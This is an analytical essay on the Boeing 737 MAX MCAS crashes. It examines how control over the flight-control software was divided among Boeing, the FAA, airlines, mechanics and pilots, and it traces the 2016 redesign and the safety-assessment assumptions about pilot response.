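# The Boeing 737 MAX MCAS accidents as a failure of distributed control

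## The aircraft, the parties and what it means to control an automated function

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet that entered airline service in May 2017. Two crashed within the next two years. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after it left Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after it left Addis Ababa for Nairobi, and all 157 on board died. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a faulty sensor on each aircraft sent false readings to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crews tried to raise it. The US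 regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020.

Before those flights, engineers had designed MCAS, assessors had judged its risks, regulators had approved the aircraft, airlines had bought it, mechanics had serviced its sensors and pilots had flown it. It is harder than it looks to say whether any of them was in a position to control the software. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence, where developers, assessors and users divide the work of oversight in a similar way.

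### An old airliner with new engines

The MAX is a derivative, a new version of an aircraft that the regulator has already approved. The FAA issues a type certificate once a manufacturer has shown that a design meets the airworthiness rules. It certified the first 737 in December 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative of that aircraft. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by KNKT, the Indonesian committee that investigated the Lion Air crash, describes the rules for such changes. A manufacturer can add a changed aircraft to an old certificate if the FAA finds the changes too small to need a new one. The manufacturer can then reuse some of the original analyses and tests, and the older rules still apply where it does. Boeing applied for an amended certificate in 2012, and the FAA approved it on 8 March 2017.

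This arrangement is sensible because it avoids proving again what decades of flying have already proved. But it also directs attention to whatever the manufacturer and the regulator agree is new, so a change they regard as a variation on something old is likely to get less scrutiny.

Boeing chose a derivative of the 737 in 2011 because Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320 and, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It planned to save fuel with larger engines, but the 737 sits too low to leave room for them. It was designed when passengers climbed stairs to board and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand. The engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, hung only 17 inches above the ground, compared with 29 inches on Boeing's 757. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines farther forward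 and higher up.

The move changed the aircraft's pitch behavior, or how its nose rose and fell. The relevant measure is the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This differs from the angle of the nose to the horizon, so a slow aircraft in level flight can have a higher angle of attack than a fast one in a climb. Lift increases with the angle of attack up to a point. Beyond that point, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift. The usual remedy is to push the nose down. The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one at a time.

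The committee's staff write that adding thrust when the MAX was already at a high angle of attack raised the nose further and brought the aircraft closer to a stall. Thrust is probably not the whole explanation, because a large engine casing ahead of the wing also produces some lift at high angles of attack, and lift that far forward tips the nose up. Certification requires a wind-up turn, which is a tightening turn at high speed and a high angle of attack. As pilots pulled back on the control column during this manoeuvre, they felt its resistance slacken, although the rules require a smooth force. Boeing's engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, found that these did not solve the problem, and settled on software.

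MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the back of the aircraft, which pivots as a whole on the 737. The elevator, a flap along the stabilizer's rear edge, moves with the pilots' control column and handles moment-to-moment changes of pitch. For longer-lasting changes, the pilots use trim. They press a switch and a motor changes the stabilizer's angle, so the aircraft holds its attitude without a steady pull on the column. KNKT describes trimming as a crew's common reaction when the column becomes heavy.

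MCAS was part of the Speed Trim System, which already moved the stabilizer automatically on the older 737 NG when a pilot was flying by hand. MCAS was dangerous because of how far it could move the stabilizer. FAA (2020) found that several MCAS commands in a row could leave the stabilizer so far out of position that the crew could not compensate by pulling back on the column, which moves the elevator. The crew then had to keep trimming the nose up or use the two cutout switches in the cockpit, which remove electrical power from the stabilizer trim.

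### Who was supposed to decide what

Eight groups of people make decisions about an aircraft like the MAX before it carries passengers and for as long as it flies.

| Party | What it was supposed to decide |
|---|---|
| Boeing | What MCAS should do, how badly it could fail, and whether the design met every applicable rule |
| Boeing's suppliers | How their own components could fail and how repair shops should check them |
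| The FAA | Whether Boeing had shown compliance, and which findings to keep in its own hands |
| Boeing's authorized representatives | Whether particular designs and parts complied, acting for the FAA |
| Foreign regulators | Whether to accept the FAA's approval for their own airlines |
| Airlines | Whether each aircraft was fit to fly, who maintained it and how crews trained |
| Repair shops | Whether a repaired sensor read correctly, and whether it worked once installed |
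| Pilots | Whether to accept the aircraft for a flight, and how to respond when something failed |

The authorized representatives are Boeing employees, chosen by Boeing, who check compliance on the FAA's behalf under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, which the FAA granted Boeing in 2009. The FAA delegates this work largely because it has too few staff. In guidance that KNKT quotes, the FAA acknowledges that heavy workloads limit its people to "a small fraction" of certification work, and a government audit in 2011 found that at one manufacturer such designees had made about 90 percent of the compliance decisions on a new aircraft. The same guidance tells the FAA to involve itself directly whenever a decision is critical to safety, but FAA staff have to identify those decisions from the manufacturer's own design descriptions and project plans. If the description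 makes a function look minor, the FAA may never get directly involved.

Parties throughout the table depend on others in this way. Indonesia's regulator validates any aircraft type that an Indonesian airline wants to operate, but it works on a design that another country's authority has already approved. Under Indonesian rules, an airline remains primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft even if it pays another company to maintain them, and this includes obtaining safety information from whoever is responsible for the design. The captain must determine that the aircraft is in a condition for safe flight, but in practice does so by reading the maintenance log, talking to the engineer if one is available, and trusting the people who signed.

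Distributed control is control divided in this way among the people who design, assess, operate and use a system. Aviation has relied on it for decades, mostly with good results, since each party can check something that the others cannot. The danger is that nobody examines the system as a whole. In June 2019 the FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), carried out by technical staff from NASA, foreign aviation authorities and the FAA itself, which led to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports the reviewers' finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents that went to the FAA.

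### What counts as control

One quick answer is that the pilots controlled the aircraft, because they were in it with their hands on the column. People who argue about autonomous weapons have dealt with this kind of answer for years, and their debate produced the phrase "meaningful human control". This is the principle that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Governments and campaigners adopted the phrase before anyone had worked out in detail what it required.

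*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a theory of control meant to cover civilian machines as well. It first argues that being present is not enough for control. A person can be "in the loop" and still have no influence over the parts of the process that matter most, or know too little to do more than press a button when a light comes on. The theory draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may see every reason to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to act on those reasons because of the phobia.

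The tracking condition applies the demand for responsiveness to machines. A system's behaviour must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the result. The condition covers what would happen as well as what does happen, an idea that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If a system uses some method to detect a fact, that method must be one that would report the fact if it held and report its absence if it did not. The system's behaviour must also change when the reasons of the relevant people change. One of their examples is an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but was found to be detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

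MCAS failed in much the same way on both accident flights. It was designed to push the nose down when the angle of attack was dangerously high. On both flights a sensor falsely reported such an angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down when no designer, regulator or pilot had a reason to want that.

Under the tracking condition, a system can override the person using it and still be under human control, so long as it responds to the reasons of designers, lawmakers or others along the chain. That seems right for airliners, since some automatic protections exist to resist a pilot's mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that two people can accept the condition and still disagree about whose reasons ought to count, and that a system under full human control can serve bad ends.

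Their tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. No single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The example is uncomfortably close to MCAS, with engineers in place of the programmers and pilots in place of the commanders, except that the pilots had not even been told in their flight manuals that MCAS existed.

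Besides identifying who is to blame after a crash, tracing is meant to ensure that somebody in the chain is "capable and motivated" to prevent the harm. The two philosophers argue that an airline pilot ought to check that an aircraft's systems will let him do his duty in an emergency. But he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for that check, and if they have failed him, the responsibility may be theirs. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, draw a practical rule from the same theory, that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They also name aviation safety as a field where societies have settled on morally acceptable solutions. That assessment is generous, given that the MAX had been grounded three years earlier.

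Tracking and tracing are hard to apply to eight parties one at a time, but a simpler test keeps most of what matters in them. A party controls an automated function if it knows what the function does and has the means, time and reason to change or stop it.

Knowledge has to include how the function behaves when its inputs are wrong, not just that it exists. The means might be a line of code, the legal power to refuse a certificate or a switch in the cockpit. The time needed depends on the means. Engineers need months to rewrite flight software, while a pilot close to the ground may have seconds to find the right switch. A reason to act is the easiest part to overlook. People who know about a weakness and could remove it often leave it alone if they have seen no sign of trouble or are rewarded for keeping to a schedule.

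A party can pass this test using knowledge it gets from others, as long as that knowledge arrives in time to be of use. The test has to allow this because nobody in a modern industry could pass it unaided. Regulators and airlines, for example, learn what they know from manufacturers. But one party's knowledge and another's ability to act do not automatically add up to control. If an engineer knows of the weakness, a pilot has the switch, and nothing passes from one to the other, they do not control the function, either separately or together.

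A party can also fail the test without being at fault. A mechanic who fits a sensor that another company miscalibrated may have followed the manual exactly. A regulator that lacked knowledge because it never asked is harder to excuse. KNKT separates failure from fault in its own work, which it does only to improve safety and not to assign blame or liability.

Eight parties had duties related to MCAS or the sensors it depended on. Did any one of them know how the software would respond to a false reading, and also have the means, the time and a reason to stop it?

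## How MCAS worked and how its authority was increased

Boeing's engineers had the best chance of passing that test. They decided when MCAS would act, which sensor it would use and how far it could move the stabilizer, and they could change any of this before the MAX entered service. Between December 2015 and June 2016, some of them saw the danger and asked what would happen if a sensor failed or MCAS activated repeatedly, both of which happened on each accident flight.

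### A function for the feel of the column

FAA (2020) describes MCAS as a way of correcting how the control column felt. The slackening that pilots felt in the wind-up turn mattered because growing resistance in the column warns them that the aircraft is near its limits. The column also became too light as the MAX approached a stall. Both situations lie outside normal flying. MCAS added the missing resistance indirectly by turning the stabilizer to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to hold the nose up. Once the manoeuvre was over and the angle of attack had fallen, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

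JATR's reviewers considered this a new use of the stabilizer, which had previously been used to trim the aircraft, not to change the feel of the control column. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes their argument that a special FAA review of this use would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

Boeing has insisted that MCAS was a handling aid and not a protection against stalling. After the second crash, Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, said that MCAS gave pilots the handling qualities they preferred. One critic, Greg Travis, a software expert and private pilot quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argued that Boeing had built an unstable airframe and then tried to mask the instability with software. JATR's reviewers thought that MCAS might count as stall protection, depending on how the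 aircraft behaved in a stall without it.

Boeing's internal documents partly support the critics. When engineers proposed a stronger MCAS to senior managers in 2016, they titled the presentation "Stall Characteristics – Mitigation". Two days later a manager wrote that the change dealt with a special case of stalls at high altitude with the flaps up. But stall characteristics include how an aircraft feels and responds as it slows towards a stall, so the title also fits a handling aid. According to the FAA, it and Boeing ran a long series of stall tests after the crashes to confirm that the MAX met the rules on stall behaviour with MCAS on or off. The FAA also maintains that the aircraft could not meet the rules on column force without MCAS. It seems the MAX could stay in the air without MCAS but needed it to be certified.

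On balance, Boeing's description is closer to the truth, but it is a weak defense, because a function meant to adjust the feel of the column didn't need enough power to overcome the pilot's column inputs.

### From a false reading to a nose-down command

In the version that the FAA certified, MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with the aircraft's speed. Flaps are panels that pilots extend from the wings for take-off and landing, so MCAS could not act until the crew retracted them during the climb.

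Pilots set the flaps and switched the autopilot on or off, but MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, switching between them with each flight. It did not check one sensor against the other, so it could act on a false reading even when the other sensor's reading was correct.

These sensors sit on the outside of the fuselage, where boarding bridges and birds can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of damage to these sensors on US aircraft since the early 1990s. CNN searched FAA data and found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Neither count gives a failure rate, and the chance of a failure on any single flight is clearly tiny. But a designer has to expect failures across a fleet of airliners flying several times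 a day for decades.

Once the three conditions held, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, no faster than the older Speed Trim System moved it with the flaps down. It made only a small movement at high speed, where a control surface has more effect, but could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. It then stopped. In a real high-angle manoeuvre, the pilot would lower the nose, the angle-of-attack reading would fall below the threshold, and MCAS would remove its nose-down trim and reset.

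If a faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle of attack, the pilots' trim inputs could still reset MCAS. Either pilot could override a command by pressing the electric trim switch on the control wheel, and MCAS reset when the pilot released the switch. The FAA notes that this happened after a press "of any duration". Five seconds after the release, if the reading was still high, MCAS began another nose-down command.

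MCAS would therefore have issued only one command if the pilot never touched the trim switch, but a pilot who naturally trimmed the nose back up set off the next command by releasing the switch. This logic is understandable when the angle-of-attack reading is true, because a pilot who has just retrimmed an aircraft that is still at a dangerous angle may well need the extra resistance again. When the reading was false, the pilot's correction led MCAS to push the nose down again without need.

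Each MCAS command also moved the stabilizer a further fixed amount from its current position, regardless of what that position was. If a crew reversed only part of one command, the airplane was still trimmed too far nose-down when the next command began.

### How quickly the commands added up

MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement of 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds. If a pilot responds to each command with only a brief press of the trim switch, too short to move the stabilizer much, MCAS starts again five seconds after the press ends. The second command finishes about 24 seconds after the first began, with the stabilizer nearly 5 degrees from its starting point. A third would take it to about 7.5 degrees after 38 seconds, if the stabilizer could travel that far.

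Partial corrections slow the stabilizer's movement out of position but do not stop it. If the crew trims back 1.5 degrees after each MCAS command, the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees out of position at the end of the first command, 3.5 at the end of the second and 4.5 at the end of the third. To keep the error from growing, the pilots have to fully reverse every command until they use the cutout switches, extend the flaps or find some other way to stop MCAS.

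These figures are the worst case, since MCAS made smaller movements at higher speeds. But the crew could lose control well before the stabilizer reached its mechanical limit. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Indonesian investigators tested the failure in a MAX simulator and found the column "too heavy" to move after two uncountered activations. A nose-down aircraft also accelerates, and the faster airflow increases the force from a stabilizer that MCAS moved at low speed.

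### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing's first version of MCAS was much weaker. It activated only at high speed, in manoeuvres like the wind-up turn, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. A false angle-of-attack reading in a steady climb should not have activated it, because the g-force would not have been high. Once activated, MCAS could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees, which would take about two seconds at 0.27 degrees per second.

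Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly as it neared a stall at low speed, so Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to cover those conditions. An aircraft can slow towards a stall without any unusual g-force, so MCAS could no longer depend on high g-force to activate. It also had to move the stabilizer further, because control surfaces have less effect at lower speeds. The new maximum of 2.5 degrees was just over four times the old one.

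| | First design | Design approved in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds covered | High | High and low |
| Triggers | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | One | One |
| Largest single movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time for that movement at 0.27 degrees per second | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |

Both changes made sense for the new purpose. But the g-force trigger had prevented a false angle-of-attack reading from activating MCAS on its own, and without it one faulty sensor could activate MCAS at its most powerful. The wider range also included the lower speeds of the climb after take-off, when an airliner has little height to lose. An engineer who compared the two designs only as solutions to a handling problem could easily have missed how much more dangerous a false reading had become.

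Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the redesign on 30 March 2016 at a meeting on Boeing's campus in Everett, Washington. Teal later told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing says that it told the FAA about the wider range many times, but JATR found that the company had not updated its certification plans to describe it.

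### The tanker's version

MCAS was new to commercial aircraft, but Boeing had already built a version for the KC-46A Pegasus, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the Boeing 767. Unlike the 737 MAX, the tanker needed MCAS because its balance shifts as it pumps fuel into other aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes several differences between the two versions.

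| | KC-46A tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One |
| Commands | One per activation | Repeated, if the reading stayed high |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited, so that pilots could counter it more easily | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| How pilots could switch it off | By pulling back on the column | With the cutout switches |

On the tanker, pulling back on the column switched MCAS off. This safeguard would have stopped MCAS from doing its job on the MAX, where Boeing installed it to add resistance when the pilot pulls back in a wind-up turn.

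That excuse does not apply to the other differences. Every MAX already had a second sensor that MCAS could have used, and MCAS could have done its handling task with a limit of one command per activation. Boeing made both changes after the crashes and kept MCAS. The tanker therefore rules out the most charitable explanation of the MAX's design, that nobody at Boeing had yet thought of a safer one. It doesn't show that the MAX's engineers considered the tanker's safeguards and rejected them. They may have thought that a weak function for rare manoeuvres did not need such safeguards, which would have been easier to believe before March 2016 than afterwards.

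### Boeing's own requirements

Boeing required that MCAS "shall not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. Both requirements appear in internal documents from March 2016, when managers approved the redesign, and in a June 2018 revision.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure persuasively concludes that MCAS broke both requirements on the accident flights. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, came close to accepting this. He testified at a hearing in October 2019 that when the crews did not trim out MCAS as Boeing had assumed they would, it put the aircraft into a dive from which they could not recover.

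It is less obvious that the requirements could have prevented this, because "objectionable" is a matter of judgement and a pilot who tests MCAS with accurate sensors may find nothing to object to. To find the problem, somebody had to ask how MCAS would interact with a pilot when its sensor data was wrong.

Early on, Boeing seems to have focused mainly on the risk that MCAS would fail to act when the pilot needed it. A design memo from November 2012 included a mock-up of a cockpit light for that case. Boeing later dropped the light, and Hamilton testified that the existing warning for a Speed Trim System failure had taken over its purpose. In notes from a May 2014 meeting, an employee wondered whether a warning was necessary, since it was unclear what the crew would do about it. Pilots would at least have learned from the light that MCAS existed, but it was not designed to warn them that MCAS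 was pushing the nose down when it should not have been.

### Engineers ask about false readings

On 17 December 2015 a Boeing engineer, who was also one of the company's authorized representatives, asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether the system made some check. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes no reply, and Boeing left MCAS relying on one sensor. The question became far more important three months later, when Boeing redesigned MCAS.

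The same engineer looked at MCAS again after a test flight on 13 June 2016. During a low-speed manoeuvre, the test pilot had found MCAS working against him when he tried to trim the aircraft. The engineer studied the flight data, saw that the "ratchiness" of MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended a formal report. One of the test pilots then logged the problem in Boeing's system for tracking unresolved faults.

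Two days after the flight, an engineer asked colleagues what would happen if the angle-of-attack or speed reading was faulty. One replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately". This was wrong about the failure that mattered. The aircraft's data units can detect a broken or shorted circuit in a sensor. A damaged or miscalibrated sensor, however, can keep sending a plausible but false number, and the original MCAS had no second reading to compare it with. The mistake may have been innocent, since the two engineers could have had different faults in mind.

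In another exchange, about repeated MCAS activation, an engineer asked on 16 June whether the trouble on the test flight was a safety issue or only a certification issue. A colleague answered on 20 June that he did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position. He had correctly described how a crew could lose control of the aircraft, more than two years before Lion Air 610, but still did not treat it as a safety issue.

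Boeing held a review meeting on 22 June to settle these points. The participants decided to raise the angle at which MCAS activated, so that it would no longer interfere with trimming in the test-flight manoeuvre at about 13 percent above stalling speed. According to the minutes, this was an "easy fix" for "no real requirement violation". The participants also discussed the possibility of a sensor wrongly reporting a high angle of attack. They reasoned that other systems would react to the same fault, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and that MCAS was "small in comparison". They saw no need for a redesign or more flight tests.

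The higher threshold helped only when the sensor was right, because a large enough sensor error would exceed either threshold. The comparison with other systems was also weak, since a stick shaker can startle and distract a crew but does not move the stabilizer. The word "small" might have been defensible for a function that could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, but the participants' colleagues had raised the limit to 2.5 degrees less than three months earlier.

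These people had much of what control requires. Between them they knew that MCAS depended on one sensor and could push an aircraft steadily out of trim. They could also propose a software change, and the FAA's certificate was still more than eight months away. But they saw no reason to act, because each reply had made the concern seem minor.

Boeing defended the decision in a written response to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It said that its technical experts and pilots had considered the possibility of a faulty sensor activating MCAS repeatedly, and had decided against a redesign because crews could manage the situation with well-understood techniques. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, Boeing had said that its engineers and test pilots judged repeated activation "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation". In the same presentation, it acknowledged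 that this reasoning was in an email about the 22 June meeting and not in the formal certification documents.

This defence makes it difficult to argue that nobody at Boeing foresaw the failure. It also depends on Boeing's assumption that pilots would trim away the whole of each command before the next one began. Otherwise, repeated activation is worse than a single one.

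## The safety analysis and its assumptions about pilots

In 2012, four years before the June 2016 meeting, Boeing assumed in its formal safety analysis that pilots would trim away each MCAS command. Boeing was then judging for the first time how much harm MCAS could do by activating without cause. That judgement determined how reliable MCAS had to be, and therefore whether one sensor was enough.

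### How severity sets the standard

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or acted when it should not, and place the result in a severity class. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how closely the engineers must examine it. The lowest class, minor, covers slight effects. KNKT describes the three above it.

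| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too burdened to be relied on | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

KNKT uses these rates when it analyses MCAS. Elsewhere it summarises FAA guidance from 1988, which had only three classes, and gives the limit for major failures as one in 10 million.

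Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation as major in normal flight, and as hazardous only in the wider range of flying that includes manoeuvres like the wind-up turn. Because of the major rating, Boeing did not have to do a detailed failure modes and effects analysis, which works out what happens when each part fails, or a fault tree, which traces a dangerous event back to every combination of faults that could cause it. KNKT believes the failure modes analysis could have exposed the reliance on a single sensor. The major rating also allowed that reliance, since a designer would generally need two sensors to meet the standard for a hazardous failure.

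This classification is circular. A failure is classed as hazardous partly because the crew can no longer be relied on, so engineers must judge how well pilots will cope before they can choose the class. If they assume that pilots will cope, the failure stays in the major class, where the rules require less analysis of whether that assumption is true.

### Where the pilot enters the analysis

Boeing made its first assessment in late 2012, in an engineering simulator that moves like a real cockpit. Boeing examined an unintended MCAS command that ran to its limit, then 0.6 degrees, and a three-second runaway, which moves the stabilizer 0.81 degrees. It rated both as major. Boeing found that a pilot could hold the nose up with the column alone and then relieve the load with the trim switch. The cutout switches were available but not required.

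The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of the assumptions behind this rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unintended movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way. It also assumed that this would not take exceptional skill or strength, that pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

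These assumptions seem reasonable for a simple failure, but they did not fit MCAS well. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally interrupts any electric command to trim the nose down. Boeing had to disable this feature while MCAS was operating, so a pilot who pulled back, the most natural response, could hold the nose up for a while but could not stop the stabilizer from moving.

The memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer tells the crew to use the cutout switches. Boeing reasoned that pilots would recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway. But KNKT points out that false MCAS activation doesn't look like a typical runaway, because the stabilizer keeps stopping and responds to the trim switch.

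The assumption about immediate trimming came from the FAA's flight-test guidance. The certification rules limit the force a pilot using both hands must apply to the column to 75 pounds for a short time and 10 pounds for a long time. The guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will trim at once, so that the larger forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration". This assumption does not account for a pilot who keeps pulling without trimming, perhaps because he is busy with something else.

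According to KNKT, Boeing also followed FAA guidance in expecting pilots to respond within three seconds. In the FAA's guidance on autopilot failures, a test pilot in a climb should wait at least three seconds after recognizing the failure before starting to recover, and recognition should normally take at least one second. The three seconds are therefore a minimum delay, meant to keep the test from being too easy, and are not evidence that airline pilots will have acted by then.

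Boeing's analysis depended on how pilots responded as well as how soon. KNKT found that the Lion Air crews generally pulled back on the column within two or three seconds but took longer to use the trim switch, which was the response that mattered for MCAS.

### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

On 1 November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator. He found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure learned of the test from a Boeing document that set out the requirements for MCAS. According to the document, Boeing had typically observed reaction times of about four seconds.

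The slow reaction first appears in the version dated 8 July 2015. Boeing updated the document six times between 2015 and 2018 and kept the finding in it, but never gave the finding to the FAA. The revision dated 30 March 2016, the day managers approved the more powerful MCAS, contained both the new limit of 2.5 degrees and the warning about slow pilot reactions.

At the rate MCAS used, the stabilizer would travel 2.7 degrees if a pilot took 10 seconds to respond. The original MCAS would have stopped it long before then, but the redesigned version could move it almost that far in a single command. The effect also depends on speed and altitude, so this arithmetic cannot show that the redesigned MCAS would have reproduced the test result. But it was a good reason to repeat the test with the new limit and a slow pilot.

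A catastrophic result for one slow pilot does not contradict Boeing's "major" rating. An engine fire could also destroy an aircraft if nobody responded to it, and designers reasonably assume that pilots will respond. But designers also need to know how often pilots will fail to respond. A typical reaction time of four seconds does not show this, because the danger comes from the unusual pilot, or from an ordinary pilot on an unusually bad day.

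### How often could a crew fail?

A simple calculation gives a sense of the reliability that Boeing was asking of pilots. It is only an illustration. Let *p* be the chance per flight hour that a sensor falsely reports a high angle of attack and activates MCAS, and let *q* be the chance that the crew then fails to respond in time. If every such failure destroys the aircraft, the rate of losses per flight hour is

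*p* × *q*

To meet the catastrophic standard, this must be no more than 10⁻⁹, so *q* can be no more than 10⁻⁹ divided by *p*.

KNKT provides two ways of estimating *p*. About 250 MAX aircraft were in service when Lion Air 610 crashed. KNKT assumed 2,000 flight hours for each, counted both sensors, and arrived at one failure in a million hours. That estimate rests on a single event, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The 737's longer record suggests a lower rate. Boeing reported 25 stick shaker activations in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million hours, mostly because of failures in angle-of-attack sensors.

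| Chance of a false reading per flight hour (*p*) | Where the figure comes from | Largest acceptable chance that the crew fails (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | The most that the major class allows | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | KNKT's estimate for the MAX | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | The longer 737 record | About 1 in 100 |

Even the easiest of these targets is demanding for crews who have a few seconds to deal with something they have never seen. It would also be hard to show that they met it. To be 95 percent confident that crews fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, Boeing would have needed about 3,000 simulator trials without a failure, or about 300 for a rate of less than once in 100.

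If Boeing had tested 100 pilots and only the one in November 2012 had been too slow, *q* would be estimated at one in 100. The design would then roughly meet the catastrophic standard on the most favorable estimate of *p* and miss it by a factor of ten on KNKT's. Airline crews are unlikely to do better than test pilots in a simulator, who probably expect something to go wrong.

Using a second sensor would have greatly reduced this reliance on the crew. If MCAS had needed both sensors to report a high angle, and their faults were independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be *p* squared. With *p* at one in a million, that is one in a trillion, far below the standard's limit even if no crew ever responded correctly. Real faults are not fully independent, since birds or a bad repair can affect both sensors, but the true chance could be many times higher than this estimate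 and still meet the standard.

The calculation also uses the same *q*, the crew's chance of failing, whatever caused MCAS to activate. This was badly wrong when the cause was a faulty sensor.

### The alarms that the simulator left out

In the hazard tests, Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer directly, at the rate and for the length of time that MCAS would have moved it, without simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response to unintended MCAS activation regardless of the cause.

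But the cause changes what the pilots experience. A sensor that falsely reports a high angle of attack can also set off the stick shaker and make the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The shaker can start as the aircraft leaves the ground, while MCAS activates only after the flaps are up. A crew may therefore already be working on one apparent emergency when MCAS creates another. KNKT adds that the shaker's noise could have kept pilots from hearing the trim wheel spin, which was one of the signs Boeing expected them to use to recognize the problem.

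The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. Neither the simulator tests nor the written safety assessment examined how a crew would choose which procedure to carry out first. The NTSB cited research showing that competing alerts can overload pilots and narrow their attention, which can delay their response or lead them to deal with the wrong problem first. Boeing had therefore used a value of *q* measured without the competing alerts that crews would face in an actual failure.

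This criticism is convincing because the gap was present in the tests before the accidents, so it holds whether or not the accident pilots performed well. The NTSB was working from preliminary information about the crashes, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said when it released the recommendations that they did not include an analysis of the pilots' actions.

Measuring *q* properly would have been difficult. The NTSB cited a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but the FAA still did not require manufacturers to use them. Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop such methods and write them into its rules. It also wanted manufacturers to reconsider their assumptions about pilots on every other large FAA-certified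 airliner, accounting for all possible alerts.

### What Boeing reassessed in 2016, and what it did not

Boeing revisited the rating after the redesign of March 2016 and kept it at major. At high speed, the limit had risen only from 0.6 to 0.65 degrees, so Boeing's engineers decided that the simulator results from 2012 still applied. At low speed, where the limit was now 2.5 degrees, Boeing says that pilots tried the full movement in the simulator and rated it only minor. The overall rating followed the more severe high-speed rating. Boeing did not have pilots test a three-second runaway at low speed because it considered this less serious than a full MCAS command.

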